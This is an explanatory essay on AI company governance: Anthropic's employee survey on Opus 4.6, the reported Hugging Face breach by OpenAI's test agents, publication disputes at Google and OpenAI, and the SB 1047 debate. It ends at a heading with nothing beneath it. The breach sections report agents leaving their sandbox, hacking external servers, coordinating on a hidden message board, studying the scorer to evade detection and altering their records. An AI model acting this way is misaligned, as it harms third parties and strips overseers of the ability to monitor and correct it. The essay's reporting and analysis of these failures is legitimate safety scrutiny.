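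In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. It deliberately included some who were not heavy users, since heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that, with improved tools and *scaffolding* (the software that organises a model's work), the model could become "a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher" within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

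Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Some of their other answers were hard to reconcile with a yes. For example, a respondent might think that the model could replace a researcher but also that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 of 16.

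The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say. They also had a report from the testing teams and a separate internal team's critique of it, and they decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone". It also published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, written to the standard of the affirmative case. It had promised in November to do this for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

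The promise was a sensible response to inductive risk, because writing an argument is much less of a burden than holding back a model. Anthropic would have written the report whatever the 16 people said, so the survey mattered less than it first appears. At a threshold that required expensive safeguards, Anthropic couldn't so easily act regardless of what its staff said.

### How much the answers can show

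The evaluation group METR examined the survey in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field.

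One of METR's main objections was to the multiple-choice answers. The lowest chance a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had seen a 40% chance of reaching the threshold within three months, Anthropic would still have had a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR treated the sample size as a lesser problem. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had sincerely answered no, up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed (at 95% confidence). They weren't a random sample, and asking more people would do little to correct errors they all share. METR doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

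The respondents also had reasons to answer no. They worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and many presumably owned some of its shares. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and its introduction said the survey was "one of our main inputs" in deciding whether the model had reached that level. Another heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". A yes could create work for colleagues, and the organisers would know who had given it. METR thought the wording might have biased answers downwards, and that people might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of what they said.

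Employees could also feel pressure to say yes, either because they fear automated research or because they are proud of the product. Nothing published shows that any of the 16 gave a dishonest answer. The more serious problem is that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, and a second conversation might have changed their minds.

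METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but then the result is 15 noes and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, because the company's risk report had left out the word "modest".

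Anthropic used surveys mainly because a model can pass every short test and still fail at a researcher's job, which involves weeks of loosely defined work with other people. Building tests for that might be slower and less accurate than asking people who had used the model. The company also noted that it already relied on expert judgement about other dangers, such as biological weapons. This is a fair argument for asking the staff, but it doesn't justify the "<50%" box. METR also made the more basic objection that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing any researcher, for instance by doing all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfect answer to Anthropic's question would therefore leave out part of the danger.

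The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Later in 2026 the company turned to other kinds of evidence for Claude Opus 4.8, using a new threshold and giving examples of the model falling short of a human researcher, such as making things up or skipping easy checks. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new threshold is too high and that Anthropic should say openly if a model has passed the old one. It adds that many of the listed failures look like laziness or dishonesty, which a later model might stop showing.

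In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This approach avoids asking 16 colleagues for a verdict, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models, working as agents that acted on their own over many steps, left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal research prototype that OpenAI had never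 intended to release did most of it, together with a version of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's own timeline includes several missed chances. In May a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation could continue. The worst of the attack came between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

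The company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. But it stressed that the agents had been trying to complete a test, and that models in internal evaluations ran without the safeguards it applies to public products.

### Two employees' emails

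On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the breach. In emails the newspaper saw, they wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. They also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) ("OpenAI staff warned before AI lost control, but executives ignored them").

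The AI critic Gary Marcus quoted the story's opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) and called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, raised the emails in a letter to Altman on 29 October, a month after the story. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. The Democrats also raised OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and asked for answers by 13 November.

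The Times saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning. It is less clear that heeding it would have prevented the breach. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once, on a system that it did not monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the results (The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarised their account). This supports the employees' complaint, as does a later experiment in which OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But engineers who already know what an attack looked like can more easily build a monitor that catches it. And when a security tool raised an alert in June, the people who received it let the test continue.

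### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR reported that, with a few noted exceptions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, in an account reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

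The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They said the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could stop it from noticing the cheating, and that the agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Many news reports had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, but the agents had found a way to produce answers to any task within hours. The cheating matters for the employees' warning because a company that relies on a test score without watching how the model gets it would be easy to fool.

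But the investigation couldn't establish how managers had handled the earlier signs of trouble. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The May sightings, the June alert and the months in which the two employees sent their emails all fell outside that period. In a statement from his office, Rep. Casar said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing (Blumenthal, 2026).

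METR was more positive. It thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and called this "an excellent precedent". A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that US accident investigators get after a plane crash. Both views are reasonable, because outsiders rarely see such material from inside a frontier AI company, but in this case OpenAI chose which week they would look at.

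### The pause

After the breach, OpenAI restricted tests of models that could run code or use outside tools. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. It postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had done smaller evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that this was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 AI company employees were petitioning at the time for a way to slow development.

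Some of the changes were meant to last. OpenAI began monitoring its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely, isolated models more strictly during tests, and built faster ways to stop an evaluation. In August it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which is the counterpart of Anthropic's policy and dated mostly from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also attributed the timing to the possibility that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. By the end of September the company had paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Casar and his colleagues wanted the pause to continue until there was independent oversight.

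The two employees had asked for better monitoring, and OpenAI introduced it after the breach. The breach itself gave the company an overwhelming reason to make the change, so it would be wrong to credit the employees' emails. If anything, the emails affected how outsiders judged the company afterwards, because executives could no longer say that nobody had raised the problem.

### Asking for an opinion, or receiving one

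Anthropic asked its employees for their opinions, wrote down the question, counted the answers and published the totals, including the five answers it later set aside. METR could use those records to criticise the survey in detail. The two OpenAI employees, by contrast, had volunteered a concern, and their executives had no published procedure for answering it. Outsiders learned of the exchange only because someone showed the emails to a newspaper.

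The two companies' practices were more alike in other ways. Both left the decision with executives who also had a product to release. Anthropic's staff were in a hurry too. They used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to fix the software that was testing it. The company admitted that a model with bad intentions could exploit this, but thought the risk was low in this instance. When employees at either company pointed to more danger, the people who had to deal with the consequences responded, at Anthropic by asking them to clarify and at OpenAI by reminding them of the schedule.

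A formal survey also covers only what its organisers thought to ask about. Anthropic's questions were about whether a model could replace a researcher, so respondents had no natural place to report that a test environment was insecure. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, the first of them in April. A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. Every company in this position should have to answer that question, because emails like the ones at OpenAI otherwise become public only by chance.

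Formal authority to stop a test would help, but it isn't enough. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June could have stopped the evaluation but judged it unnecessary. They might have decided differently if they had known that another team had seen the same message board a month earlier, or that two colleagues had complained to executives about monitoring.

### The auditors

In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House on dates for bringing in more people to make such judgements. They promised that by 31 December they would form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. The controls should stop models from accessing "digital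 or technical systems in unexpected ways" (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), which is roughly what went wrong in July.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments gives employees a right to take a concern to the auditor. Much will depend on the auditors' contracts. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of its survey. It didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. An auditor who accepted the same terms as METR could find a serious problem and be unable to publish it if the company objected.

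## Company control over what researchers publish

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review under a contract METR had signed. Companies can also veto papers by their own staff. A researcher at Google or OpenAI normally needs the company's approval before sending a paper to a conference.

Companies have good reasons to control what their researchers publish. A paper can reveal a method that cost millions to develop, or show attackers how to break a product before engineers have fixed it. It also carries the company's name, so readers may take it for the company's position, and a careless paper can embarrass everyone who works there. But a manager can cite any of these reasons to stop a paper that is merely bad for business, and the researcher usually can't prove that this was the real motive.

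### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and four others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the large language models that now run chatbots. The paper argued that training such models uses a lot of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change benefit least. The models also learn from more text than anyone can check. Much of it comes from places where young men in rich countries do most of the writing, so the models absorb those writers' prejudices. The paper described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without understanding what they mean. People trust the result when they shouldn't because it sounds fluent. Later models have made the claim about meaning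 much harder to defend, but the points about energy and data don't depend on it.

Google had a commercial interest in the subject. It was already using a large language model in parts of its search engine, as Fortune (2020) noted.

The paper passed internal review in October 2020, and the group submitted it to an academic conference. In November, Google told Gebru to retract it or at least remove the names of the Google employees. Gebru asked Megan Kacholia, a vice president, for an explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). She then offered to remove her own name if Google met conditions that included telling her how the review had worked, according to a letter by her colleagues reported by Vice. If Google refused, she would work out a departure date with the company. She also emailed an internal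 group about Google's lack of progress on diversity and its interference with the paper.

On 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, Google replied that it could not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation. It wanted her to leave at once because parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had threatened to resign unless managers identified the reviewers, according to ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*. Gebru said Dean had fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a post that Information Age reproduced. She had only set out conditions and said she would respond after her holiday.

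Her description fits the known facts better. She had said she might leave, but Google chose the date and gave her email to colleagues as the reason for it. An employer doesn't need to complain about someone's conduct to accept a resignation. Google's message therefore shows that it ended her employment early because of that email. It doesn't show that the paper was the reason, though the dispute over the paper led directly to her leaving.

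### Was the paper good enough?

Fortune reported that Dean told staff the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication. He said that it left out important studies, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the group had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the two weeks Google required. Colleagues answered that Google regularly approved papers at equally short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

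Dean had a point about the energy figures. The paper cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson, Dean and others calculated that this was 88 times too high for a company with data centres as efficient as Google's. But that study came out after the dispute, and an author can correct a figure or add a reference in an afternoon. The conference also had its own reviewers to look for such faults, and it accepted the paper and published it in March 2021.

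If poor scholarship was the problem, the obvious remedy was a revision. Removing the Google authors' names would have made the paper less awkward for Google without improving it. This is probably the best evidence that Google was worried about more than the references.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had that year introduced an additional review for papers on "sensitive topics". In at least three cases, reviewers had asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light, and a manager had told one group of researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in their paper. A company may reasonably want its lawyers to read a paper about its handling of location data, for example. A request for a positive tone is harder to justify because it has nothing to do with accuracy or secrecy.

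### The protest, and Mitchell's dismissal

Within two days more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). They accused Google of "research censorship" and a "retaliatory firing". Some academics stopped reviewing Google's papers for conferences, which depend on volunteer reviewers. Google was the largest contributor to AI conferences at the time, as VentureBeat (2020) pointed out, so a wide boycott would have hurt the company. The timing was also bad for Google because the US labour board had just accused it of illegally dismissing workers who organised protests over other matters, as Fortune (2020) reported. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for how the company had handled Gebru's departure, but he did not say that Google had fired her.

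Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account and said the account had copied thousands of files and shared them with people outside the company. Axios reported that she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, saying she had breached its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal.

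Copying confidential files is an ordinary reason to dismiss someone, even if the files contain evidence of discrimination. But a company that wants to get rid of a critic may also enforce a rule more strictly than usual. Google hasn't published how it treated other managers who broke the same rules, so outsiders can't tell whether it did this to Mitchell. Retaliation against her therefore remains an allegation, and Google's stated reason for dismissing her may well have been sufficient.

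On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google said it would change how it handled sensitive departures and tie part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals. The following week, Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive-topics review had been confusing, and he asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Managers also promised a clearer process for approving papers and began testing a questionnaire to help authors judge the risk in advance. These changes addressed part of Gebru's complaint about secrecy, but Google still had the final decision on what its researchers could publish.

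Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 to do research independent of large technology companies. Mitchell joined Hugging Face. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and includes a note that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names. Language Log, a blog by linguists, remarked that the affair seemed unnecessary. The dispute also made the paper famous, and "stochastic parrot" became a common term outside AI research.

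### Helen Toner's paper

A company has less control over a researcher who works elsewhere, but it can still object. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board and a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper examines how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It uses the idea of a *costly signal*, an action that a company would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said, because the action would hurt the company if it later broke its word.

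One of their examples compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They credited OpenAI with publishing a long account of GPT-4's risks, but said its earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed that account and encouraged competitors to cut corners. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until a similar product was on the market. They treated the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

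Altman complained to Toner that the paper was harmful at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The New York Times later published part of an email in which he told colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. In a 2024 interview, she said Altman had then lied to other board members to try to push her out.

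The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". He returned within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Toner gave up her board seat but kept her job at Georgetown. She has said that the board acted because Altman had withheld information for years, not because of the paper, so it would be wrong to say she lost a position for publishing it.

Altman's objection would be strong at most companies, where directors owe loyalty to the firm and are expected to criticise it in private. OpenAI was unusual because a nonprofit board controlled it and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity. A director could reasonably think that this duty included telling the public when a competitor had behaved more carefully. She could also have warned her fellow directors before publishing, without weakening the research.

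### Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for over six years, and by October 2024 he was advising its executives and board on how ready the company was for *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about because so many people were checking what OpenAI published, from so many angles. The limits on publishing had "become too much" for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them.

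Press accounts often give this as the reason he left, but he gave two others and said it was hard to rank them. He wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, about a company he worked with every day, and he had already told its leaders most of what he thought they should do. He seems not to have believed that OpenAI had silenced him. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, that he believed OpenAI's leaders would agree, and that most people offered a job there should probably take it.

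OpenAI split up Brundage's team at the same time. Fortune (2024) connected this with other departures, reporting that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August. Brundage described it more calmly, saying that most of the team went to other groups and its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. He also said in 2024 that people dismissed urgent warnings from inside the industry as hype, and that this was one reason to leave. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of AI companies.

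### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Researchers now needed several approvals, and papers the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", a remark repeated in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. That 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models, so Google has already seen a competitor benefit from research it published.

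The head of the research software company Iris.ai complained that DeepMind's rules would slow innovation (The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). They might, but someone who fears catastrophe could welcome a delay in spreading methods that make AI more powerful. Six months is also a short time to keep a commercial secret.

Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab did not block papers on security flaws and published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. That would explain a delay, but not the withholding of an unflattering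 comparison, which reveals no method and doesn't help attackers.

Leaving the company doesn't necessarily free a researcher to speak. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that DeepMind staff objected in 2026 to contracts that banned them for life from criticising Google, and that in November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce this against people who had left.

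### OpenAI's economists

By 2025 OpenAI's economists were also in a dispute over what the company would publish. In March 2023 it had published *GPTs are GPTs*, in which three OpenAI researchers and a University of Pennsylvania economist estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of US workers. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left.

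One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and went to METR. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) says the team scaled back studies of vulnerable jobs. Critics also noticed that the chief economist, Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser who specialises in damage control (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). Around the same time the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

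OpenAI replied that its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. That is a reasonable expectation for a company that causes some of the problems. But it can also become an excuse to delay publication, because a study of job losses may be ready years before anyone has a remedy.

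The evidence of suppression here is weaker than in Gebru's case. No manuscript that OpenAI refused to release has become public, and nobody says the company fired an economist over one. Still, the departures show that at least one well-informed person thought the pressure was serious enough to quit over.

OpenAI has since published more about jobs. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, into those at risk of automation, those likely to be reorganised or to grow, and those that AI will hardly change. One heading reads "Early evidence does not show a simple displacement pattern". That may be accurate, but it also suits a company accused of playing down job losses, and OpenAI filed the report under "Global Affairs" on its website. OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* lists layoffs among the subjects the economists study.

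In October 2026 OpenAI released data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). Outside economists can compare the data with employment figures and draw conclusions without OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI still chooses which data to release. OpenAI also started a series of essays in which staff write on their own behalf. Asirvatham and Mokski say in *The future of the firm* that their essay gives their own views, not the company's. A disclaimer like this largely removes the worry that readers will mistake an employee's opinion for company policy, so a company that allows one has less reason to block a paper.

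### When review becomes suppression

Of the reasons employers give for restricting publication, secrecy is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. For instance, how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described this problem in talks between AI companies and outside evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar promise, but people familiar with the talks said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information, according to Radar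 Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

If a company objects to a paper to protect a secret, it should be able to identify the sentences that reveal it and let the author publish the rest. If its concern is quality, it should say what is wrong and accept a corrected version. Both explanations become much less convincing if the company refuses every version of the paper or won't say who objected. By this standard, Google's treatment of Gebru looks bad, while DeepMind's six-month embargo looks fairly ordinary because it is temporary.

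It also matters whether a company applies its rules equally to favorable and unfavorable findings. Suppose a company reviews 100 papers that are favorable to its products and 100 that aren't, and blocks 4 of the favorable papers and 30 of the others. This would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the unfavorable papers might more often describe flaws that attackers could use. Outside readers bound to secrecy could grade all 200 papers for quality and sensitivity without knowing which had been blocked. If the company had still blocked far more of the unfavorable papers among those with similar grades, quality and sensitivity could hardly explain the difference. No frontier AI company has published figures that would allow this comparison.

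Even those figures would leave out papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal. Drug companies created a similar problem in medicine by publishing their successful trials and withholding the failures. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling the first patient, which makes it easier to notice when results never appear. An AI company could do the same for studies of job losses or of its models' failures by announcing each research question before the results are known.

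## Expert testimony on California's SB 1047

A company can stop its researchers from publishing a paper, but it has less power over what they write to a governor. In 2024, AI researchers lobbied California's politicians for and against Senate Bill 1047, which was meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, and Yann LeCun opposed it.

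### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who *fine-tuned* such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. An early version, described in an analysis by the California State Senate, had a threshold for computing power but none for cost. The sponsors added a cost threshold because computing keeps getting cheaper, and small companies might eventually have reached 10^26 operations.

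The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The MIT survey of catastrophic risk used a financial threshold 200 times as high.

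Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol with secrets removed. The developer then had to test the model before release, and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

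### The case for signing

On 7 August 2024 Hinton and Bengio wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought the risks probable enough to justify safety tests. The law would add little to large developers' costs, they argued, because these companies had already promised many of the same precautions voluntarily. But they did not trust promises alone, because the companies had strong commercial reasons to break them.

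They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument doesn't quite work, because a company has to pay for auditors and lawyers whether or not its model is dangerous. It would work better for a law that punished only actual disasters, since a sceptical company could then ignore the danger and be punished only if it turned out to be wrong.

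Bengio defended the bill again a week later in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He wrote that society can't let corporations "grade their own homework", but he also praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks. The bill's audits partly reconcile the two statements. His argument about *open models*, which anyone can download and modify, was more convincing. He cited one that people were using to generate child pornography. Its terms of use forbade this, but the developer could no longer take the model back.

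In September, current and former employees of the leading companies also sent Newsom a statement, writing that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their testimony was useful because people who build the models know better than a law professor whether such tests are practical. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number of signatories at around 120. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 and reported that 37 of them then worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

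### The case against

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", opposed the bill in a Fortune article on 6 August, *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024). She argued that developers can't predict every use of a model, so holding them liable for misuse would make them too cautious. She thought a mandatory "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, which university researchers need because they can't afford to train their own. She also objected that the bill did nothing about existing harms such as bias and deepfakes.

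Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of very severe harms, so nobody would need to predict every use.

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the bill made a "fundamental mistake" by regulating AI technology instead of its applications (quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*). The same model can help a student write an essay and a criminal carry out an attack, and Ng would rather have laws about the attack. Regulating applications works well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but less well for an anonymous attacker using a downloaded model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view of AI as normal technology is also weakest in that case.

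LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was most worried about open models. The Nation (2024) quoted him warning that without them AI start-ups "will just die", a prospect he called "pretty apocalyptic". He also thought the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. An *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* addressed the worry about open models. Its signatories used such models in their own research but thought that some future models might be too dangerous to release, just as researchers in other fields sometimes decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk.

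Politicians drew on both the researchers' opinions and their papers. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues, as having "debunked" a claim about language models. Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that apparently sudden jumps in ability often result from how researchers score the answers. This is relevant to whether anyone can foresee a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that models won't acquire one, since an ability that grows smoothly can still become dangerous.

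### Two claims checked against the text

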